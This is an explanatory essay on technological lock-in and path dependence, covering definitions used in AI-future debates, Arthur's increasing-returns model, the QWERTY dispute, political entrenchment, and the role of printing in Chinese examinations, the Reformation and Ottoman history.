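# Can technology lock in values? Historical evidence and its bearing on AI

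## What it means for a technology to lock in norms

Lock-in occurs when a feature of a society becomes so hard or so unlikely to change that past events continue to determine later outcomes. Economists have mostly applied the term to technical standards. Philosophers and researchers concerned with the long-term future now also apply it to moral values and political power, and much of their interest comes from what they expect artificial intelligence to make possible.

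Most of the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart because of George Stephenson, the engineer of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Stephenson used the gauge of the mining tramways near Newcastle, where he had done his early work, and added half an inch to give the wheels more room. That gauge accounted for 58.2% of the world's railways in 2000, according to Puffert's *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (2001). Footbinding in China lasted far longer than railways have existed. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (2023) dates it from the 10th century to the early 20th. Binding usually began when a mother wrapped the feet of a daughter of about five. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (PLOS ONE) found that 57.3% of 7,481 women interviewed, all born before 1943 in mostly rural, inland areas, reported having had their feet bound, if only for a short time.

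A rail gauge lasts because it is built into the track and into the wheels of every wagon that runs on it. Footbinding had no such physical constraint, yet a great many families continued it for centuries when any of them could have stopped with their next daughter. The questions are whether technology has also made values or power last, and whether AI would do so more strongly than earlier technologies did.

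The second question is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and aligned AI. AGI is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and aligned AI is AI that reliably pursues the goals its controllers intend. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of values for at least millions of years. It leaves largely open how likely anyone is to build them.

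### Three definitions and where they part

Ord (2020) writes of "getting locked into a bad set of futures" in *The precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's long-term potential. These futures include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a civilisation that survives in some terrible form. Ord considers civilisation locked in when key aspects of its future have become "almost impossible to change".

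Ord's wording doesn't specify who would be making the change. Suppose a ruling council fully controls the army and the courts. It could lift censorship tomorrow, but it doesn't want to, it picks successors who don't want to either, and nothing suggests that this will ever stop. Change is almost impossible for the council's subjects but easy for the council, so Ord's wording gives no single answer about whether the censorship is locked in. Ord plainly had such societies in mind, though. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions on the forum LessWrong, recounts that Ord's list of dystopias includes one that a small group enforces on everybody else and another that the people themselves misguidedly want.

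Finnveden and colleagues reject the "impossible to change" wording because it requires specifying which options each actor has. They point out that this is difficult when the actors were created to dislike certain changes. For example, it is unclear whether an AI system can permit elections if it has the power to do so but was built never to want them. Finnveden and colleagues therefore define lock-in by uncertainty. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. The uncertainty is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still has to treat the weather, or the exact DNA of people not yet born, as chance.

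Under this definition, the council's seizure of power was a lock-in event if many futures for the press were open beforehand and only censored ones are likely afterwards. We can judge this without settling what the council "could" do. Value lock-in is the same idea applied to the values of those with power. Before the event they might have come to hold many different values, but afterwards they are very unlikely to adopt any from outside a narrow set.

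Finnveden and colleagues concede that this definition groups a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions with a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and is willing, but unlikely, to change its mind. The definition is also hard to apply to history, because we can observe only one past, not millions of civilisations. Historians have to argue case by case for the range of outcomes that might have followed from 1830, or from the 10th century.

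The philosopher William MacAskill accepts most of this but thinks "lock-in" is an awkward term for it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether present actions can shape the far future, he calls the uncertainty definition the best available. But "lock-in" suggests a trap with no way out, and the central cases people want it to cover include rulers who could change society but never will. The locked-in feature also need not stay fixed. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligent AI, the winner's system of government might change a great deal over time, yet which country won could still matter for as long as civilisation lasts. MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", for which he sets three conditions: the effect could easily not have occurred, its expected duration is a meaningful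 fraction of civilisation's, and it predictably changes how good or bad the future is. Because the uncertainty definition relies on "notable" uncertainty and "significant" reductions, which are matters of degree, there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and weaker kinds of path dependence.

This formulation is more cautious than the one in MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, which compared history to molten glass that can take many shapes now but may cool and set. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, called that picture's assumptions contentious, including that society is relatively plastic at present and that history runs from early plasticity to later rigidity. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objected that the book conflated two processes. In one, a lasting power with stable values takes over and forbids deviation. In the other, competition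 among many groups gradually selects the fittest values. Both would narrow the range of likely futures, but only the first requires anyone to intend it.

The definitions also disagree about inevitable outcomes. Suppose every society that took up farming was bound to become more hierarchical, whoever its first farmers were. The hierarchy might then be almost impossible to change, and so meet Ord's test. It would fail the other two, because there was never any real uncertainty to remove and no early event that could have gone differently. A technology can therefore hold an arrangement in place without path dependence.

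Path dependence is the least disputed of these terms. It means that an outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone another way. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Kapeller, 2024) applies the idea to devices, social norms, income distributions and political institutions. It treats lock-in as the last phase of the process, when a dominant standard is unlikely to change from within. This sense of "lock-in" is much weaker than the one philosophers have in mind, because a shock from outside can still end it. By contrast, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on AI and human beliefs, counts a belief as locked in only if its entrenchment is irreversible.

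"Entrenchment" is a safer term than "lock-in" for most historical cases. A norm or power structure is entrenched when it has become difficult to change, for any length of time, and lock-in is the extreme case. The sociologist Paul Starr, interviewed by DiMaggio in *Democracy's Long Game*, uses "entrenchment" neutrally, applying it to the rule of law and old-age pensions as well as to privilege. He distinguishes deliberate entrenchment, such as writing a rule into a constitution because constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws, from entrenchment that arises because a policy's effects create support for it, as happened with Social Security in the United States.

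### What stays fixed, and for how long

Four things can become fixed: a device or standard, such as Stephenson's railway gauge; a norm, such as footbinding; a power structure, meaning who gets to decide; and the values of the powerful, meaning what they want. Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

A technical standard can outlast the power structure and values it began under, as Russia's railways show. Engineers commissioned by the tsarist government chose a five-foot gauge in the 1840s, and according to Puffert's figures, the former Soviet countries were still using it in 2000. The gauge outlasted both the tsarist and Soviet regimes and whatever values went with them, so its persistence is not evidence that technology preserves regimes. Power structures can also outlast their values. Hanson notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can continue more or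 less indefinitely while their values change greatly. Values can also outlive the people who first wrote them into law. MacAskill's Forethought essay gives the example of the liberal ideas in the US Constitution, which have persisted since the 18th century in modified but recognisable form.

The arguments about AI mostly concern power structures and the values of the powerful, while much of the best-documented history concerns devices. A study of keyboards or rail gauges can show that an early accident may have lasting effects, but not that a ruling group could use a technology to keep its successors loyal.

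Claims about lock-in should also specify duration, at least roughly, as decades, centuries or indefinitely. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own seven-foot gauge for more than fifty years before it finished converting in 1892. Hitler's promised thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire about a century. Footbinding lasted around nine hundred years, which is probably near the upper limit for recorded social practices. Finnveden and colleagues use "indefinitely" to mean at least millions of years. The Pyramids of Giza, at some 4,500 years old, have stood for less than half of one percent of a million years.

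Historical evidence therefore covers only the first two scales. It can show how arrangements lasted for decades or centuries and what ended them. Any claim about the third scale has to rest on an argument that the usual causes of change would be absent. MacAskill, in the Forethought essay, compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in a slot. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that past upheaval must continue, but nobody has watched a civilisation settle, as people have watched many roulette balls do. MacAskill also suggests that a short scale might turn into a long one if leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure themselves for another twenty, and then another forty. If that is right, evidence about decades matters more than its length would suggest, because the process would have to begin in the first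 decade.

### Cause, contingency and endings

Three questions apply to every case: whether the technology caused the entrenchment, whether things could have gone otherwise, and what ended the arrangement or could end it.

Causation is often the hardest to establish. In the footbinding surveys, girls who did handicraft work, and above all work for sale, wages or barter, were more likely to have bound feet. Spinning by hand may have given families a reason to keep young daughters sitting at work, so that a textile technology helped to sustain the custom. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* offers a rival explanation, that binding was an investment women made in competing for husbands, even though it reduced their capacity to work. But *Economic correlates of footbinding* cites earlier research which found that, for most women in the early 20th century, binding made no significant difference to whether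 they married or whether they married into a better-off household. That weakens the marriage explanation for the last generations but leaves open why the custom took hold some nine hundred years before. Nor does a correlation between spinning and binding show which led to the other.

The question of whether things could have gone otherwise comes from a 2022 technical report by MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, which sets out a framework for assessing the long-run importance of events. It separates persistence, how long a state of affairs lasts, from contingency, how things would have turned out without the event that brought it about. The two are easy to confuse because something that has lasted for centuries tends to look as if a single founding moment must explain it. The evidence of contingency is unusually good for the rail gauge. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract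 had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and his son Robert later told a parliamentary commission that his father had adopted the gauge in use in his home region rather than proposing one. Puffert concludes that with another builder the line's gauge would almost surely have been different. Railways also began separately in many regions and settled on different gauges, so historians have something close to repeated trials, which are rare for norms and regimes.

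An entrenched standard can give way when the balance of costs shifts, as happened with rail gauges in North America. By the 1860s the continent had nine separate regions, each with a common gauge. Nearly all the variant lines converted between 1866 and 1886, as long-distance traffic grew and companies merged or cooperated closely enough to share the gains. Spain, where conversion was estimated to cost $5 billion, kept its broad gauge on most lines.

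The cause of footbinding's decline is disputed. The usual account credits reformers, missionaries and government bans. Yet in the surveys, whether a woman had known of a prohibition as a girl did not correlate with whether she had bound feet. This is only an indirect measure of what the adults around her knew, but many women also told interviewers that they had unbound their feet to avoid a fine and bound them again once the danger had passed. In the cities and along the coast, the custom died out while textile mills were being built. Melissa Brown, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that it is therefore unclear whether urban families stopped because of the campaigns or because factory thread and cloth had undercut what their daughters made at home. If factory goods were the cause, a new technology ended a norm that home textile production had helped to sustain.

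Arrangements that still stand are harder to judge, because their strength may never have been tested. Starr told DiMaggio that a legal rule can look entrenched only because no determined opponent is trying to undo it.

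## Models of how early choices become hard to reverse

Railway companies kept copying Stephenson's gauge because a new line usually gained more from matching its neighbours than from having a slightly better width of track. Economists call this pattern increasing returns, because each new adopter makes an option more attractive to the next. It is the most widely used explanation of how a small early event can have unplanned effects that last for generations.

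### Two technologies and a random queue

The best-known model of increasing returns is by the economist W. Brian Arthur. He set out a first version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Four leading journals rejected it over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*. The version most people cite is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

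Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each permanently chooses one. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more buyers choose it, perhaps because engineers learn to improve it or because there are more people to share it with. Each buyer chooses the technology that has the higher value at that moment, combining their own preference with the benefit from earlier purchases. The two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, as if determined by coin tosses. This randomness represents small events that an observer couldn't see even if they knew every buyer's preferences.

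The following numbers are invented. Suppose A and B are telephone networks that cannot connect to each other. With no other subscribers, an A-fan values a connection to A at 10 and to B at 5, and a B-fan does the reverse. Each existing subscriber adds 2 to a network's value for anyone who joins. If three A-fans come first, all three join A. The table shows the choice a B-fan would face on arriving at each stage.

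| A's subscribers so far (B has none) | Value of A to a B-fan | Value of B to a B-fan | B-fan's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | B |
| 1 | 7 | 10 | B |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | B |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | A |

A B-fan chooses A once A's lead in subscribers exceeds the strength of the fan's preference divided by the value that each subscriber adds. Here the threshold is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, so a lead of three is enough. A-fans already prefer A, so from then on everyone chooses A and the lead can only grow. B takes over the market in the same way if it gets three subscribers ahead.

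The same three A-fans and three B-fans can produce three different outcomes, depending only on the order in which they subscribe. If the A-fans come first, A ends up with all six subscribers. If the B-fans come first, B does. If the two kinds alternate, each network has three subscribers and either could still win.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a guide to the mathematics, treats A's lead as a random walk between two barriers, like the old problem of two gamblers who bet on coin tosses until one is broke. In the invented example, each network starts with an even chance, and the contest lasts nine arrivals on average. If the first arrival is an A-fan, A's chance rises to two in three, and if the second is too, it rises to five in six. The odds also depend on how strongly people prefer one network. If A-fans preferred A by 11 points instead of 5, B would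 need a lead of six to win them over, and A's chance at the outset would be two in three.

Reversing the result gets steadily harder. When A leads by three, a subsidy of 2 points for new subscribers to B would bring the next B-fan back. Fifty arrivals later, the subsidy would have to exceed 101 points.

Early choices don't lock in a technology when adoption makes it less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Buyers then turn to whichever technology has fewer adopters, and in Arthur's model the two technologies end up with half the market each, regardless of the order in which buyers arrive.

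The model makes some strong assumptions. Buyers can't wait to see which technology wins, can't switch later and take no account of what later buyers will do. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody cuts prices to build up a lead. It also assumes that the benefits of adoption keep growing. Arthur notes that if they level off, the two technologies may share the market indefinitely. He thought that letting buyers look ahead would probably not prevent lock-in, because believing that A will win is a reason to choose A.

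Conventions, like machines, can become hard to reverse. Arthur's examples include the side of the road that people drive on and the direction that clock hands turn. The clock in Florence cathedral, whose dial Paolo Uccello painted in 1443, runs anticlockwise. That convention died out after about 1550, although clockwise hands are no better at telling the time.

### The dispute over QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) gave the theory its most famous example. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, and Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics more or less finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY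 machines, and other inventors were finding ways to avoid the jamming altogether. One rival keyboard, the Ideal, had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly converging on QWERTY.

David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s and which typists first learned on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, which gave more people a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David names three conditions that together produce this kind of lock-in: parts that have to fit each other (here a keyboard and a typist's memory), costs that fall as a system spreads, and investments that people cannot easily undo.

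David also believed that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". The evidence came from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a rival keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. Typists who switched to it supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

The Navy's study of the Dvorak keyboard was unconvincing. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak improved their speed by 75 percent, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY improved by 28 percent. But the Navy compared the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the starting scores was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading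 expert on time-and-motion studies and reportedly ran the experiment. Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University conducted a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on a Dvorak keyboard. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster.

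Little evidence supports the claim that QWERTY is much worse than the alternatives. In an encyclopedia survey of path dependence, Puffert cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that it is about 10 percent less efficient. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at 6 percent or less.

Their criticism of David's account of how QWERTY won was much weaker. They showed that typists on other keyboards also won speed contests, and they argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on their own layouts. Puffert points out that they offered no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years when QWERTY became dominant. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout was about the best solution its designers could have found, with the resources of 1873, to a serious but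 temporary problem. That makes the design look less accidental, but it doesn't explain why people kept using it after the problem was gone.

Some laboratory evidence supports the critics. In a 2009 paper, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for participants in experimental markets who stuck with an inferior product. They found none, according to Jane Takes On History's 2021 blog post *Battle of the Keys*. But in David's account, the main obstacle to switching was losing a skill that had taken years to acquire, and people in an experiment don't face that loss.

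### When a better option is available

Much of the QWERTY dispute was about whether lock-in leaves people worse off than they need to be. Lock-in can last without harming anyone, as when a country drives on the left for centuries.

Arthur had a version of the model in which everybody loses, and Puffert reproduces its numbers. All buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains one point with every ten adoptions, whereas B starts at 4 and gains three. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone who follows. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number. This happens without any chance event, because each buyer considers only their own purchase.

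Liebowitz and Margolis replied that an owner of B who saw this coming would sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. In their view, the market has not failed when an arrangement lasts if nothing better exists, people could not have known about the better option, or switching would cost them more than they would gain. The interesting case is an arrangement that people could profitably replace but don't, and Liebowitz and Margolis said nobody had demonstrated one. QWERTY probably isn't one, since Puffert accepts that changing keyboards would cost more than it saved.

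Britain kept using small coal wagons until after the Second World War, although the economist Thorstein Veblen was already calling them "silly" in 1915. Puffert cites Scott's estimate that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. After the state nationalised both the railways and the mines, replacement followed quickly. The rules about who owned the wagons therefore contributed to the delay at least as much as the physical equipment did.

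This test is harder to apply to norms and regimes, because people have to agree on what counts as better. Coal wagons can be compared by cost, but censorship may benefit a ruling council while harming its subjects. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme does not account for outcomes that benefit some people and harm others.

### Increasing returns to power

The political scientist Paul Pierson thinks that increasing returns are at least as important in politics as in markets. Part of his argument in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) carries over directly from technology. A political party is expensive to set up, and people prefer to join one that they expect others to join. Once laws and public agencies exist, people make plans and learn skills that depend on them, so abolishing them becomes more disruptive.

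Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on large American voluntary associations as evidence of how long organisations can last. Each association had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least 50 years, and 10 were still above it at the end of the 20th century. The other 30 had fallen below it by then, although some still had many members.

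The more important part of Pierson's argument is that the winners of a political contest can often use their authority to change the rules in their own favour, and then use the extra power to change more rules. This has no counterpart in Arthur's model, where people who buy a telephone don't get to decide the terms on which the next person buys one. To use invented numbers again, a party that wins 51 percent of the vote might redraw the electoral districts so that it needs only 48 percent next time, and then get the figure down to 45. It would have turned a narrow victory into a large advantage without persuading any more voters. Pierson adds that such power becomes less visible as it grows, because opponents who expect to lose stop fighting openly. This is one way Starr's untested rules could come about.

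Mistakes are also harder to correct in politics than in markets. A firm with a bad product loses customers to its competitors, but citizens cannot easily move to another state. Voters often can't tell which policy caused which result. Politicians tend to have short time horizons, and many political institutions favour the status quo. In a market, a far-sighted owner can sell a better technology below cost to get it adopted, but politics has no equivalent because nobody can patent a better constitution.

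These are good reasons to expect power to reinforce itself, but they don't establish how often it does. Winning can also provoke resistance. Pierson acknowledges that an early event may matter because it sets off a reaction in the opposite direction, but he limits "path dependence" to the self-reinforcing cases for clarity. That definition is reasonable, but a forecast based only on those cases would make regimes look more durable than they are.

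### Momentum and built-in politics

Pierson's argument does not depend on technology. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, gave technology a larger role. He used the term "technological momentum" to describe how a technological system, as it grows, influences society more and becomes harder for society to influence. Such a system includes companies, engineers, laws and training as well as equipment. Investors and city governments can shape an electricity network while it is new. Later, it is harder to change because thousands of people have jobs and skills that depend on it, and much of the equipment has no other use. A road network built for cars can gain momentum in the same way.

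One of Hughes's cases was the German chemical company BASF, which had built up plant and expertise in high-pressure chemistry to make ammonia. In the 1920s, as part of the larger firm IG Farben, it applied those skills to making petrol from coal, which cost far more than ordinary petrol. In 1933 the firm secured a price guarantee from the new Nazi government, which wanted a domestic supply of fuel. Hughes argued that the commitment to the technology had helped draw the company into the agreement. Momentum gave a powerful firm a reason to cooperate with the regime, which is a much weaker effect than keeping the regime in power. Hughes also thought momentum could be overcome. A system can change direction if enough of the conditions supporting it change together, much as nationalisation removed several obstacles to new coal wagons at once.

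Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that technical objects can "embody specific forms of power and authority". The essay's most famous example is the roughly two hundred low bridges over Long Island's parkways, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building between the 1920s and the 1970s, specified low bridges to keep buses off the parkways. This would have made it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who often relied on buses, to reach the public park at Jones Beach. If Winner is right, the bridges could have gone on excluding people long after Moses lost power, without anyone enforcing a rule.

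The evidence about Moses's intentions is thin, however. In a later preface, Winner traced the story to the recollections of Moses's associate Lee Koppelman in Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker*. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges agreed that Moses was undemocratic and a "structural racist" but argued that the bridges did not show it. Parkways of the period generally had low bridges, and the authorities banned buses and other commercial vehicles from them anyway. Joerges also found that people had exaggerated the story as they retold it. One German journal article claimed that Moses had left New Yorkers no other route to the beaches.

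According to Joerges, an ordinary regulation kept the buses out. The low bridges may still have mattered, because they would have made the ban expensive to lift. This is a weaker kind of entrenchment than Winner described, and it doesn't depend on what Moses intended.

In another of Winner's examples, which involves no plot, researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that made sense only for large farms. Winner reports that the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. This is better evidence that a machine can redistribute power. But the harvester broke up an existing arrangement, and whether it then protected the new one is a separate question.

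Constructivist sociologists object that a design does not determine its own effects, because users interpret it in different ways. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's standard example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Athletic young men enjoyed it as a daring sport, but many other people thought it dangerous, and their objections helped create demand for the lower "safety" bicycle that replaced it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that people's responses will depend on how they interpret it and that some will organise against it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to something that opens a door, leaving people to decide whether to go through.

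The constructivist argument is most convincing when a technology is new or easy for users to modify. A bus driver who considers a low bridge unjust still cannot drive the bus under it, but how people interpret the bridge matters more to whether they campaign for a higher one.

### From a possible mechanism to a historical cause

Models like Arthur's can show under what conditions a small early event could have had lasting effects, but not that a particular norm became fixed in this way. One could easily write a version of Arthur's model for footbinding, in which a family loses more by leaving a daughter's feet unbound as more of its neighbours bind. With suitable numbers, it would produce centuries of footbinding from a chance beginning. A model with no increasing returns would also produce centuries of footbinding if binding kept girls at their spinning and each generation had the same reason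 to continue. Cultures may keep a tradition simply because the conditions that made it useful have not changed.

The two explanations imply different endings for the custom. If the custom depended mainly on what the neighbours did, it should have outlasted the demand for homespun thread, then collapsed quickly once enough families had stopped. If it depended on spinning, it should have faded in each place as factory thread arrived. To decide between them, we would need dates and local records, preferably from places that were alike in most respects but had different early histories.

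## Printing and the fixing of authoritative texts

Printing allows a rough comparison, because much the same technology came into use under very different rulers, schools and religious authorities. It supported an orthodoxy in China that lasted almost six hundred years, but helped break up the religious orthodoxy of sixteenth-century Europe.

Printing makes wording durable because once a few thousand identical copies are in circulation, nobody can alter the text by altering one copy. But people can keep a text unchanged and still change their minds about what it requires, so fixing a text does not by itself lock in values.

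### Zhu Xi and the civil service examinations

The philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200) wrote commentaries on four short Confucian works, the *Analects*, the *Mencius*, the *Great Learning* and the *Doctrine of the Mean*. In the 1190s the Song court banned the teaching of his school as "false learning", and he died with the ban still in force. Later Song emperors honoured him, and in 1313 the Mongol rulers of the Yuan dynasty revived the civil service examinations and required candidates to follow his commentaries. The Ming and Qing dynasties kept the requirement until the Qing court abolished the examinations in 1905.

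Government office was the surest route to wealth and standing, so families had their sons memorise the Four Books and Zhu Xi's commentaries years before they could sit an examination. Under the Ming and Qing, candidates wrote rigidly structured essays in the voice of Confucius or Mencius, which left little room for their own opinions. The examiners had passed the same kind of examination, so each generation of successful candidates set the standards for the next. This resembles the self-reinforcing power that Pierson describes.

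Printing contributed less than the examinations did. In woodblock printing, a carver cuts a page of text in relief on a wooden block, which can then print thousands of copies. Chinese printers were using this method by the ninth century, and in the tenth the government printed the Confucian classics with older commentaries. Printing was several centuries old when Zhu Xi's commentaries became the standard, and it had already spread some of the works they displaced. But it did make it much easier to impose a uniform syllabus on a vast empire. In 1415 Ming scholars completed an official compendium of commentaries on the Four Books, mostly from Zhu Xi's school, and the court sent printed copies to government schools. Commercial printers sold model essays to candidates who wanted to know what examiners liked.

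Printers also published Zhu Xi's critics. The philosopher Wang Yangming argued that Zhu Xi had wrongly rearranged the *Great Learning*, and in 1518 he published the older version. His ideas became so popular that some examiners accepted them in essays. In the eighteenth century Dai Zhen argued that Zhu Xi had read Buddhist and Daoist ideas into the *Mencius*. Zhu Xi's commentaries stayed on the syllabus despite both men's criticism, but the examinations evidently controlled what candidates wrote more than what educated people believed.

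The abolition of the examinations gives some idea of how much each factor mattered. By 1905 Shanghai printers had modern presses and could produce the Four Books more cheaply than ever. Yet Zhu Xi's commentaries soon lost their central place in education, and in 1912 the new republic removed the reading of the classics from primary schools. The test is imperfect because the officials who ended the examinations were already turning to Western learning after a series of military defeats, and the dynasty fell soon afterwards. Still, it suggests that printing could not keep the commentaries authoritative once the state stopped rewarding people for learning them.

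### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. The Catholic Church was among printers' biggest early customers, ordering indulgences, papal bulls and service books. After 1517, Martin Luther's supporters used printing against the Church. Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies in about three years. Preachers read pamphlets aloud, and printed caricatures of the pope reached people who could not read.

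Historians have long disagreed about whether printing made the Reformation succeed. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested this statistically and concluded that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The working paper, Rubin (2012), details the method and covers 756 cities in western and central Europe, recording whether each had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600.

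In a simple comparison, cities with an early press were less likely to be Protestant by 1600 (29.8%) than cities without one (35.1%). But printers had set up where they could sell books, often in large cities with bishops or universities, and cities with bishops tended to stay Catholic. Rubin therefore controlled for features such as population, self-government, trade links and distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli were based.

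Rubin then used distance from Mainz to separate the effect of the press from the effects of whatever else attracted printers to a city. Gutenberg's associates kept the technique of casting type to themselves for some years, so printing spread outwards from Mainz, and a nearby city was more likely to have a press by 1500 than a similar one further away. Distance is a valid "instrument" for this purpose if it influenced a city's religion only through printing.

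| Year | Effect of an early press, with controls only | Effect using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 0.1 points | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

These estimates come from the 200 to 361 cities in regions where religion varied. The gap between the columns shows how much the results depend on the instrument, and nobody can prove that distance from Mainz had no other influence on religion. Reassuringly, Rubin found that distance did not predict whether a city had a bishop, governed itself or was growing quickly. The estimate for 1600 is also imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 1 point to 56, and a different estimation method in the working paper produced a negative but statistically insignificant effect for that year. *A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021) also found that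 the press influenced the adoption of Protestantism, but this is not wholly independent support, since Rubin worked on both studies.

The decline over time matters most for lock-in. Rubin concludes that early printing helped Protestantism spread at first, but that politics, the arrival of presses elsewhere and the Catholic Counter-Reformation had more influence on where it lasted. From 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, so a ruler's decision could outweigh what local printers published.

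*Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a Naked Capitalism column by researchers who collected data on printing firms in central Europe, reports that Reformation ideas spread much more in print in cities where more printers competed. The effect was strongest in cities under local lords, where radical ideas otherwise faced the greatest obstacles. Several competing printers are harder to intimidate than one, and each stands to profit from a controversial pamphlet.

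Once the new churches were established, their leaders used printing to make belief and worship more uniform. Luther published a short catechism in 1529, with set questions and answers for households to memorise. The English government required every parish to use the Book of Common Prayer from 1549. On the Catholic side, Pope Pius V issued a standard missal in 1570 and made it compulsory wherever the local form of the Mass was less than two hundred years old. It remained the usual text, with revisions, until Pope Paul VI replaced it four centuries later. A medieval pope could have issued the same order, but parishes would have waited a long time for accurate handwritten copies.

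Printing also gave censors some advantages. A press is bulky and needs skilled workers, so the authorities could find it more easily than a person with a pen. By approving one copy, a censor also approved the whole edition. The English crown gave a printing monopoly to a London guild, the Stationers' Company, whose members had their own reasons to hunt for illegal presses. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) cites research showing that subversive writing mostly stayed in manuscript for centuries after printing had spread. The Church published its Index of forbidden books in 1559, but Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, used later editions to find books worth buying.

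### Why the Ottomans printed late

Jewish printers set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s, but no printer in the city issued a book in Arabic script, then used for Ottoman Turkish, until 1729. Coşgel and colleagues explain the delay by the sultans' need for legitimacy. A sultan's revenue depended on how much his subjects produced and how willingly they paid their taxes. Religious scholars encouraged them to pay by giving sermons in the sultan's name and legal opinions in his favour. The scholars' authority rested on teaching that was largely oral and passed from master to pupil, and cheap books would have let people learn without them.

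Suppose, using invented numbers, that subjects produce 100 and the sultan collects 20 percent. If printing eventually doubled production but weakened the scholars so much that he could collect only 8 percent, his revenue would fall from 20 to 16. A sultan who cared only about revenue would block printing, even though it would make his subjects much richer.

In the formal model, the ruler's revenue is proportional to θe^(γθ), where θ measures how productive the permitted uses of a technology are. It equals 1 if the ruler permits none and θ\* if the ruler permits all of them. γ is negative when those uses damage the ruler's legitimacy. If γ is below −1, the ruler does best to suppress the technology. If it lies between −1 and −1/θ\*, the ruler permits uses only until θ reaches −1/γ. If the damage is smaller still, or the technology strengthens the ruler, the ruler permits everything.

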